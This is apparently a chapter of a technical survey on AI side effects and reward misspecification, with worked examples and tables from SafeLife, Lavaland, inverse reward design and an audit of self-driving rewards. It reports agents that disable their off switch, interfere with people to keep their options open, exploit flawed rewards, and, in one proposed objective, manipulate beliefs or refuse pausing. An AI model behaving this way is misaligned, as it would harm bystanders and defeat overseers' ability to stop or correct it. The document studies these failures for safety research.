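A room with 17 states is much simpler than a kitchen. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. The grid also contains green patterns, many of them fragile, that don't affect the agent's reward. The test is whether the agent leaves them alone without being told to, and with ordinary training it does not. Side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agent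 learned to concentrate on its goals, and then stopped falling.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks. It used a single auxiliary goal, produced by a neural network that compresses the agent's view of the grid into one number, and compared the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

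| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% of the ordinary agent's |
| Remove red patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of the ordinary agent's | 39% |

Surprisingly, one arbitrary goal does this much, and the agent usually gives up no reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying a pattern lowers the value of most goals at once, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. They also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differs from its starting state. In the second and third tasks, it prevented more side effects than their own method, but the agent earned less reward. In the fourth, where the grid changes by itself, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing.

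These agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase as the number of different levels grew. The results also fall well short of a constraint. A household would welcome a robot that breaks 39% as many plates, but that robot would still violate a rule against breaking plates.

### How the measures fail

A robot that tries to keep future options open can interfere with people. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper describes a method that rewards an agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks, such as putting flowers in the vase. If a person eats the food on the table, no later task can involve that food, so the agent gains reward by taking it away first. In the sushi restaurant, the agent did this in every run. Filtering out tasks that would have become impossible anyway prevented the interference. With an approximate version of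 the method, which larger environments require, the filter reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per run.

An agent that is switched off has very few options, so disabling its off switch increases them. When Krakovna and colleagues penalised only losses of options relative to the inaction baseline, their agents disabled the switch. Penalising gains as well prevented this, which is why Turner and colleagues' formula uses the absolute change. However, the formula also penalises improvements. For example, it penalises a robot for repairing a broken cupboard door, because the repair gives the robot more options.

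*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the options in these formulas are the agent's own. Suppose the robot locks the plates in a cupboard that only it can open. It can still do everything it could before, so the penalty is close to zero, but the family has no plates to eat from. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes measuring people's power to achieve their goals instead. This would count the locked cupboard as a loss, but the paper lists other incentives the objective could give the agent, including manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused.

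The measures also don't distinguish harmful effects from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that is penalized for each kilogram of waste it releases. The penalty may favor a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty weight does not help, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one still allows the toxic waste. A designer could in principle choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, but that requires writing down those values, which the method was meant to avoid.

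Choosing λ is difficult for the reasons that apply to any fixed penalty. In SafeLife, agents stopped moving when λ was too high. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering λ in steps until the agent does something useful can take it straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids having to choose a weight by ranking a version of Turner and colleagues' penalty strictly above the task. With this ranking, the robot will never make an omelette if one of the auxiliary goals requires whole eggs.

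Work on these measures continues but mostly doesn't solve these problems. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline and acknowledges that inaction baselines can cause trouble. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) considers the measures limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. Observation is a more serious obstacle than size, since a kitchen robot cannot see into every drawer. SafeLife has billions of states, so size alone may not be the obstacle.

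Research on software agents built on language models has instead mainly tested for side effects after training, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, defines which changes the user authorised for each office task and counts any other change as damage. Across 11 leading models, damage occurred in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. This test again relies on a list of permitted changes. It works because someone wrote the list in advance for each of 201 tasks, which nobody can do for a whole household.

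### Learning from the unbroken vase

Shah and colleagues instead treat the state of the room as evidence of the norm. When the robot arrives, people have been living in the house for years and the vase is still whole, which would be unlikely if they didn't care about it.

A plate that is still whole after weeks of daily use can be strong evidence that its owner cares about it. Suppose a careless owner would break the plate with probability 0.05 on any day, and a careful owner with probability 0.001. After 60 days, the plate is still whole with probability 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05 if the owner is careless and 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.94 if the owner is careful. Finding it whole therefore multiplies the odds that the owner is careful by about 20.

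Shah and colleagues' algorithm applies this reasoning to a whole reward function. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, and θ stands for the weights. For any θ, a standard model of a fairly rational person gives the probability of each possible history. The algorithm then finds the θ that maximises

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ over all histories ending in s₀ of p(history | θ)

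where s₀ is the state in which the robot finds the room. The robot acts on a combination of this inferred reward and the one its user specified.

In a simulated room, the user rewarded the robot only for reaching a purple door. The new algorithm inferred a negative weight for broken vases, so the robot walked round the vase. In another test, with a toy train running on a track, a penalty for any difference from the starting state led the robot to break the train at once, since a broken train stays where it is. The new algorithm gave no weight to the train's position and a negative weight to breaking it. It could also recognise a welcome side effect. It inferred from a missing battery and a running train that the person wanted the train to keep running, so the robot put in the next battery when needed, whereas relative reachability treated using up a battery as damage.

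The method failed in a room where the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken. Even a careless person would have left that vase intact, so its survival was no evidence that the person cared about it, and the robot walked through the vase. The equivalent in the plate calculation is a plate packed away in the attic, which is equally likely to be whole in both households. When the algorithm was not given the person's starting position, it included more possible routes, some of them past the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

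A larger limitation is that Shah and colleagues supplied the features by hand. The algorithm could learn that broken vases are bad only because "number of broken vases" was already on its list. If nobody includes a feature for phones, the algorithm can't learn anything from an intact phone, so the original omission recurs in the feature list. The algorithm also needs an accurate model of how the world works, including how easily things break. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both the hand-made features and the model with learned ones, and its algorithm could reproduce a specific skill of a simulated robot from a single snapshot. This is progress on scale, but imitating a skill is a different task from inferring what to leave alone.

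### Two older arguments about lists

The trouble with exceptions is older than robot learning. John McCarthy called it the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980) and illustrated it with a puzzle in which people cross a river in a boat. To state exactly when a boat can carry them, one has to add that it has oars, that it does not leak, and so on without end. The plate rule runs into the same problem with eggs, parcels and windows. Krakovna and colleagues compare side effects with a related difficulty, the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 and which is the problem of stating everything an action does not change.

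In law, H. L. A. Hart made a similar argument about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he calls this feature of rules open texture and gives two reasons for it. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts. They also have not fully settled what they want, because nobody has had to weigh children's fun against quiet in the park until the toy car turns up. Lon Fuller, replying in 1958 to an earlier version of the example, argued that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. He asked whether the ban would apply to a working army truck that local people wanted to set up as a war memorial.

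Hart's second reason is more troublesome for a designer. A designer with better foresight might list more exceptions, but could not record a decision that the household has not yet made. If the robot could save a cheap vase by letting an expensive carpet get wet, the owner may have no view until it happens.

These arguments show only that a finite list will not settle every case correctly in advance. A list that covers plates, glasses and phones would still prevent many ordinary accidents. The arguments also apply to people, who follow vague rules every day. A visiting friend rarely breaks the plates or refuses to crack an egg, even without a complete list of exceptions.

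McCarthy's response was to reason by default. His method lets a reasoner conclude that nothing prevents the boat from being used unless the known facts imply an obstacle, and withdraw that conclusion if one turns up. Where cases vary too much to list, the law often requires "reasonable care" instead. This works because people broadly agree on what is reasonable and a court can decide disputed cases afterwards. The visiting friend likewise understands what plates are for, can ask, and will apologise if something goes wrong.

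So people rely on a short rule plus a great deal of knowledge that nobody writes into it. The arguments count against putting all of this into a fixed formula, but they don't rule out a machine acquiring the knowledge in some other way. Language models, which a later section covers, are the obvious candidate.

A robot without that knowledge can still ask a person. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a high impact score as a sign that the robot needs human feedback, instead of subtracting the score from the reward. The score would not need to distinguish eggs from vases, because the person can. A robot about to crack the first egg would stop and check, and could remember the answer. This works better for making an omelette than for responding to a fire, when the robot may have to decide whether to break the window before anyone can reply.

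## What optimisation does to an attribute nobody wrote down

A robot whose list of fragile objects leaves out phones has no reason to break or spare them, so it will break one whenever that makes the task slightly easier. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) write in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to all the others. In their example, a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water standing in its path.

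The robot may also do a lot of damage for very little gain. If the reward gives the vase zero weight, saving a tenth of a second is enough to justify breaking it. Amodei and colleagues say the designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

A robot that gives no weight to the vase may still pass a metre away from it, so its indifference alone isn't enough to predict how much damage it will do. The damage is easier to predict when the omitted attribute takes up a resource the robot could use for its task.

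### A budget of twelve hours

Suppose a household robot has 12 hours of working time a day. It spends x hours cleaning, y hours cooking and z hours on the extra care that keeps the crockery whole. The household's true utility, a number for how good the result is, is

U = ln x + ln y + ln z

The logarithms mean that each extra hour of anything is worth less than the one before. The owner writes a reward for cleaning and cooking but forgets the crockery, so the robot maximises ln x + ln y. This reward is a proxy, an objective that stands in for what the household wants.

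| Hours of cleaning, cooking, care | Written reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| 5.99, 5.99, 0.02 | 3.58 | −0.33 |

At first the robot spends too long on the crockery, so moving time to cleaning and cooking raises both the written reward and the true utility. After (4, 4, 4), the written reward keeps rising while the true utility falls. Once care drops below about 1.07 hours, the household is worse off than at the start, and its utility falls without bound as care approaches zero. Between the last two rows, the written reward rises by 0.03 while the true utility falls by 2.27.

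### The theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of L attributes of the world. The attributes share limited resources, so at some point more of one means less of another, and each has a lowest possible value. The robot's reward depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot pushes that reward towards its maximum. They assume nothing else about how the robot does this.

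They first show that if the robot settles in a state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If the household robot's schedule still included half an hour of care, it could move that half hour to cleaning, stay within its 12 hours and score higher, so it would not yet have reached the maximum.

That may be harmless if the lowest value is tolerable. The main theorem gives the condition under which the harm can be arbitrarily large. For any utility level u, however low, optimising the proxy eventually pushes the true utility to u or below, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete reward if and only if, for each u, the set of states that respect the resource limit and have a utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. In other words, going far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit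 or takes the utility below u.

The proof is short, and the example can illustrate it with u = 3. Of all the schedules that keep true utility at 3 or more, the one with the highest written reward is about (5.69, 5.69, 0.62), which scores 3.48. Compactness guarantees that such a best schedule exists. But the robot can beat it by taking a few minutes from care and giving them to cleaning, and the possible scores go up to almost 3.58. A robot that keeps raising its score will therefore pass 3.48, and every schedule that scores more than that has a true utility below 3. The same reasoning works for u = 0 or u = −100. (Strictly, the theorem assumes a utility that is also defined for negative values. With logarithms, zero hours plays the part of a very low minimum.)

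Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also say that the set is usually compact because the benefit of putting more resources into any attribute shrinks towards zero as that attribute grows, which is enough under some technical assumptions. The benefit can shrink because people care less about each extra unit or because each extra unit takes more resources.

The paper's example is a system that recommends posts or videos. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but reward only revenue and engagement because well-being is extremely hard to measure. In the paper's simulation, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls. Whichever two attributes the designers reward, the system eventually does more harm than good.

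### When omission does no harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) examines when maximising a proxy is harmful and finds the theorem both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In one of Neth's examples, happiness x and beauty y share resources under the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither can be negative, and true utility is x + y. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness gives about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This lowers utility from 6 to 4.25 for someone who started at (3, 3), but raises it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, for someone who started at (2, 2), because beauty cannot fall below zero.

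If the household robot must spend at least 2 hours on care, it settles at (5, 5, 2), with a utility of 3.91, up from 3.47 at the start. Any floor between 1.07 and 8 hours improves on the start, so the owner doesn't need to know that 4 hours is ideal. This is a good argument for constraints, because even a rough limit on the omitted attribute prevents most of the harm, but the owner has to think of the crockery before setting a floor for it.

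Neth argues that the theorem is too strong because compactness rules out any utility that has a worst possible value. A real kitchen contains a finite number of plates, so there is a limit to what the household can lose. Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Under this condition, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if the robot had done nothing. The condition fits most homes, since few families would accept losing all their crockery in return for cleaner floors and more cooking. It also fits a remark by Amodei and colleagues that side effects tend to be bad because they disrupt a state that may reflect people's preferences.

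The argument also depends on competition for resources. Plates in a locked cupboard take none of the robot's time, so leaving them out of the reward does no harm. A reward can sometimes protect an omitted attribute indirectly. A robot rewarded for serving dinner needs plates to serve it on, though it has no reason to preserve more of them than it uses.

Even when attributes compete, giving up one for more of another may always increase the true utility. Neth gives a case with the limit x + y ≤ 5, a true utility of x + 2y and a proxy that counts only y. At the limit, each extra unit of y requires giving up one unit of x but is worth twice as much, so maximising y also maximises the true utility. The set of good states is not compact here, because x can fall indefinitely while y rises to compensate.

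The theorem also describes the long run, and Neth points out that it gives no rate. A robot that stopped at (5, 5, 2) because of a weak search algorithm would do as well as one with a floor. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how large AI models exploit flawed rewards, reports the same sequence in practice. Early in training, a high proxy reward indicates genuine quality, but it stops doing so once training has pushed the model towards unfamiliar outputs.

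Strong optimisation is safe if the error in the reward is small for every policy the agent could choose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a proof, which assumes that a policy's written and true scores never differ by more than ε. The policy with the highest true score has a written score at most ε below its true score. The agent chooses the policy with the highest written score, so that policy's written score is at least as high as the best policy's, and its true score is at most ε lower than its written score. The agent's true score is therefore at most 2ε below the best possible.

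If the household robot's hours of care could vary only between 2 and 8, the missing term ln z would always be within 0.69 of ln 4. Adding the constant ln 4 to the written reward would bring it within 0.69 of the true utility without changing any of the robot's choices. The proof limits the loss to 1.39, and the actual loss at (5, 5, 2) is only 0.25. Without the limits on care, testing could easily mislead the owner. With the same constant added, the error is at most 0.69 in the first two rows of the table but 5.3 in the last row, which the robot reaches only by optimising hard.

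Finally, the owner could let the robot make fewer decisions. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) notes that someone who delegates only a limited set of decisions may be able to tolerate an agent whose values differ more from their own. If the robot only chooses between brands of detergent, for instance, a reward that omits the plates can do little harm.

### Including every attribute is not enough

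Even an owner who remembers the crockery might give it the wrong weight and get a bad result. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, extend the theorem to rewards that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off differently from the way people do. If people strongly enough dislike a state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some reward of this kind leads a strong optimiser to that state. In their example, an agent that runs a restaurant is rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

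If the owner in the household example gives care a weight of 0.1 when its true weight is 1, the robot spends about 34 minutes a day on care, and the true utility is 2.93, below where it started. The household gains only if the weight is above roughly 0.2. An omission is the extreme case, with a weight of zero. A misstated weight can do nearly as much damage, but it is easier to find because someone reading the reward would see the 0.1.

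Cross and colleagues show that such rewards exist, but say they cannot tell from their results how likely training is to produce one. They suggest quantilizers, agents that choose at random from the top fraction of actions instead of taking the best one. A household robot that picked a random schedule from the best-scoring tenth of all possible 12-hour schedules would produce an average true utility of about 2.7. This is still lower than at the start, but the loss no longer grows without bound.

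Other recent work describes similar misstatements. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how a small reward for an intermediate step can make an agent stay at that step and never pursue the real goal. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that language models grading code in working systems gave too much credit for surface qualities, such as clean structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects in the code's runtime behaviour.

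### Holding attributes constant or changing the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies and then combine them. In the simpler one, the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value. With a suitable written reward, any gain in that reward is a gain in true utility. But there may be no gain. A household robot that starts at (2, 2, 8) and has to keep care at 8 hours has only 4 hours left, which it already divides in the best way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. The side-effect measures in the previous section are attempts to do this.

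The other remedy is for a person to change the reward while the robot works. Without further assumptions, this achieves nothing, because the robot might do enormous damage to an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone can react. The safest choice is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only when it needs the resources elsewhere.

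The person then rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the gain in utility per extra unit of resource. In the household, the sensitivity of cleaning is 1/x. At (2, 2, 8), the three sensitivities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.125, so the owner is right to reward cleaning and cooking. At (4, 4, 4), all three are 0.25, and the owner should stop. That schedule happens to be the best possible, although in general the method guarantees only an improvement. The method also requires the robot to work slowly enough for the person to react.

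The combined method guarantees the best outcome under the paper's assumptions. At each stage, the owner rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others constant. Starting from (2, 2, 8), the owner might first reward cleaning and care while cooking stays at 2 hours, which leads to (5, 2, 5). Rewarding cleaning and cooking next gives (3.5, 3.5, 5), and rewarding cleaning and care again gives (4.25, 3.5, 4.25). True utility rises from 3.47 to 3.91, then to 4.11, and then to 4.15, close to the maximum of 4.16.

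Neth objects that this requires the person to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, when people usually use a proxy because these are hard to measure. The objection seems even stronger when the problem is forgetting, because an owner has to remember the crockery to reward care at the right moment.

Neth prefers a more modest version, in which the person watches whether things are getting better or worse overall and stops the robot if they get worse. The household would notice broken plates piling up even if it had not listed plates as an attribute. However, the effects may appear late, something else may have caused them, and stopping the robot does not undo the damage already done.

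### A reward that does not mention lava

A robot could also allow for omissions itself by treating its reward as incomplete. Amodei and colleagues suggest making an agent uncertain about its reward and having it assume at first that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a robot a way to decide which parts of its reward to doubt.

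In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps that contain only dirt, grass and the target. The robot then drives into lava, which the reward does not penalise. The proposed robot would instead treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, taking into account the maps she tested it on.

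As in Shah and colleagues' algorithm, the reward is a weighted sum of features, here including the number of grass squares on a route. Let v be the weights Alice wrote, w the weights she really wants and M her training map. Let φ(v) be the average feature totals that a robot following v collects on M. The model assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour on M that she really likes:

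P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β w·φ(v))

The number β says how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this round and gives the probability of each possible w after the robot has seen v:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the probability of w before seeing v, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(v′)) over all the rewards v′ Alice could have written.

Because M contains no lava, a robot on M crosses zero lava squares whatever reward it follows. The lava weight in w is therefore always multiplied by zero and affects neither exp(β w·φ(v)) nor Z(w). Seeing v teaches the robot a good deal about how Alice compares dirt with grass, but it doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava if those were initially independent of its beliefs about dirt and grass.

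The robot still has to plan under this uncertainty. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, a direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one lava square, and a detour takes 6 steps. The robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and 10.

| How the robot plans | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the written reward literally (lava weight 0) | −4 | −6 |
| Averages over the possible weights | −4 | −6 |
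| Assumes the worst possible weight | −14 | −6 |

Averaging gives the same answer as the literal reading because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst of a sample of plausible weights, and it takes the detour. The robot could instead start from the pessimistic assumption of Amodei and colleagues. If it gave the three weights probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the average for lava would be −4, the direct route would score −8, and averaging would be enough to make it take the detour.

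Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. In the simpler version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, and entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. In another version, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. The two sensors had always agreed in training, so the robot could not tell which one Alice's reward should depend on, and it went to the real target, where both agreed.

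The harder version had no indicator for lava. Each square gave the robot 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. The method still kept the robot away from lava. All the robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target.

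### What this caution costs

A robot that plans for the worst avoids everything unfamiliar, whether or not it is dangerous. In the table above, the numbers would be the same if the unfamiliar square were really worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expect the best use of the robot's uncertainty to be asking the designer follow-up questions, which resembles the previous section's proposal that a robot ask before cracking the first egg.

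The robot's caution also depends on what counts as zero reward. If it measures every route against staying put, it tends not to move when it is very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by measuring routes against typical behaviour in training, probably because their test maps were so similar to the training map. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen might not have a useful comparison of either kind.

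The method has a more basic limit for norms such as the plate rule. It protects things that were absent when the designer tested the reward. If plates were present and the designer forgot to mention them, the same formula can lead the robot to conclude wrongly that the designer doesn't care about them. Suppose the designer could have written either a reward that mentions plates, which leads the robot to break none in training, or one that omits them, which leads it to break one per run. The two rewards are otherwise equally good, and β is 1. According to the model, a designer whose true weight on each broken plate is −5 would write the incomplete reward with a probability of about 0.7%, while one who doesn't care about plates would write it half the time. Receiving the incomplete reward therefore raises the robot's odds that the designer doesn't care about plates by a factor of about 75.

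The inference is reasonable if designers watch their robots closely and correct what they dislike. It fails if they overlook the breakage, or if they test in a simulator where plates can't visibly break. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated the designer instead of testing how real designers behave, and they leave studies with human subjects and more realistic models of designers' mistakes to future work.

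Testing in more varied environments would help. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several training environments, and the robot combines them into one estimate of the true reward. A designer who forgets plates in one kitchen may remember them in another where they are in the way. But if none of the environments has lava, the combined rewards contain no information about it.

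*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) takes another approach, using a language model to look directly for features that a reward has left out. In simple environments, including a version of Lavaland, the method recovered a single missing feature almost perfectly. In tests with a robot arm, it could also recover two missing features one after the other, such as avoiding a laptop and keeping a cup upright. Two simpler methods that only prompted a language model also did much better than chance, but they tended to add many irrelevant features to the reward.

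## An audit of reward functions for self-driving cars

The owner who forgets the crockery and the engineer who forgets lava are invented, but *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined rewards that researchers had written for cars that learn to drive by reinforcement learning. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications, including every one they could find from a leading robotics or machine learning venue, and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, its time step, its discounting of later reward and the conditions that end a drive, so they had to contact the authors for the other nine.

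### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues devised eight checks, most of which need no training run. A reward that fails any of these four has a fault:

- It should pay for results, without adding hints about how to drive.
- It should rank two drives in the same order as people do.
- It should not make risks worthwhile that people would refuse.
- It should contain no loophole that an agent can learn to exploit.

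The other four are warning signs: a missing attribute, an outcome counted twice, a reward tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

The check for missing attributes looks for things the reward function leaves out. Amodei and colleagues noted that omitting something amounts to indifference to it. For instance, a reward that counts progress but not the passengers' experience may produce a car that brakes and accelerates hard. The checks on ranking and risk can also expose misstatements, especially wrong weights.

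Thirteen of the 19 publications failed the check on hints. Their rewards encouraged habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. One penalised every lane change, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Some ways of adding hints are guaranteed not to change which policy is best, but none of the eight closely studied papers that used hints discussed such a guarantee.

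### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Knox and colleagues checked whether each reward function scores a car that stays parked above one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Presumably everyone involved would prefer the parked car. The team could estimate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions, since the tenth paper's task did not allow collisions. Where a paper gave no route length, they usually assumed 1 km.

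| Task | Penalty for a crash | Parked | Crash halfway | Full trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |
| Junction with hidden traffic | 10 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 10 | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| City driving, CARLA simulator's original reward | up to 0.00002 | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| City driving with turn commands | 50 or 100 | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
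| Motorway | 10 | 0 | 674 | 1,358 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 50 | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| City driving from camera images | 1 | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Racing game | None | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 |

Seven of the nine rewards give the crash a higher score than parking. Only the first two in the table get the order right.

CARLA is a widely used driving simulator. Its original reward gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 for total damage, so wrecking the car lowers the reward by as much as losing 0.02 mm of progress. The main deterrent to crashing is that it ends the drive, so the car can't earn the points for the remaining 500 m.

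In some of these rewards, a wrong weight is harder to find than the previous section suggested, even though a reader can see it. In the task with turn commands, the car loses 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, but it gains its speed in km/h as points ten times a second. At 60 km/h, it makes up the 100 points in a sixth of a second. The penalty looks severe on its own, and a reader has to add up the points for a whole trip to notice that it is too small.

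### How many crashes a reward allows

The two rewards that rank parking above a crash may still allow far too many crashes. To find out, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same average score:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a successful trip scores 100, parking scores 0 and a crash scores −1,000. If p is the probability of success, driving and parking have the same expected score when 100p − 1,000(1 − p) = 0, so p = 10/11. An agent that maximises this reward will drive rather than park as long as it crashes in fewer than one trip out of eleven. If a full trip is 1 km and crashes happen halfway, that threshold is one crash every 10.5 km. When parking scores 0, the size of the crash score divided by the success score is the number of successful trips needed to make up for one crash.

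For the crowd task, p is 0.962, or about 25 successful trips per crash. The trips are only 40 m long, so that is one crash per 1.02 km. (The paper's appendix gives a crash score of −515.71, but the p of 0.962 follows only from the table's figure of about −2,342.) The reward for the junction task allows a crash every 0.11 km.

Knox and colleagues compared these figures with crash rates for American drivers. They estimated the rate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37 to account for the alcohol. Even under the crowd task's reward, the strictest of the nine, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers earns more reward by driving than by staying parked.

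This implies that the teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per crash. The motorway reward would set the same standard only if its crash penalty rose from 10 to about 2.7 million.

The comparison is rough because the human figures are based on crashes reported to the police, which leaves out many small bumps, and the scores depend on assumed speeds and distances. The indifference point also doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. All nine rewards give a completed trip the highest score, so a car that could drive perfectly would have no reason to crash. The weight matters when the car must choose between taking some risk and slowing down or staying put.

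Knox and colleagues propose choosing a better weight by expressing everything in money, though they do not carry this out. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million. If a trip is worth $20 to the passenger and deaths are the only harm, the car would need 580,000 successful trips to offset each death. Using money lets people see what the chosen price implies, even if they dispute it.

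### Missing terms and wrong weights

Eight of the nine rewards in the table include a penalty for crashing. The exception is the racing game, and Knox and colleagues say the safety standards of real roads should not apply to it. The problem with collisions was therefore almost entirely misstatement, which is perhaps unsurprising because designers of self-driving cars rarely overlook crashes.

Less dramatic attributes are missing more often. None of the ten closely studied rewards has a term for fuel, only two deal with red lights, and only one penalises acceleration. Some of these omissions may be deliberate, since a motorway has no traffic lights and a researcher working in a simulator may reasonably decide to ignore fuel. The audit doesn't show which omissions were oversights, so it is only weak evidence that designers forget what a human driver would take for granted.

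### Do heavy penalties stop a car from learning?

Small crash penalties have a practical purpose. An untrained car crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move.

Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Either way, the final reward sets how much risk is acceptable, and the leniency is only a temporary aid to learning. The reply is sensible, but they left testing it to later work.

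The audit covers research code, mostly for simulated driving, and not the software of cars on public roads. A real crash, such as the one in Tempe in 2018, needs a separate investigation. Knox and colleagues say they don't mean to condemn the papers, many of which were only trying to show that a learning algorithm worked at all.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

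Trial and error probably catches obvious faults. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes and suggest that trial and error had already removed them. The method is less useful for rare events. If a car crashes once in 1,000 trips, a designer who watches 100 test drives will probably see no crash. The designer may also end up with a reward that suits only one learning algorithm or one length of training.

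In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people an hour each to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. All 30 had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, and most were PhD students. The agent's goal was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

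The task was tiny, and yet 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. One participant gave these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, even though each number looks reasonable on its own. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at every step, while one that goes for food risks becoming thirsty on the way and losing 1 per step until it gets back.

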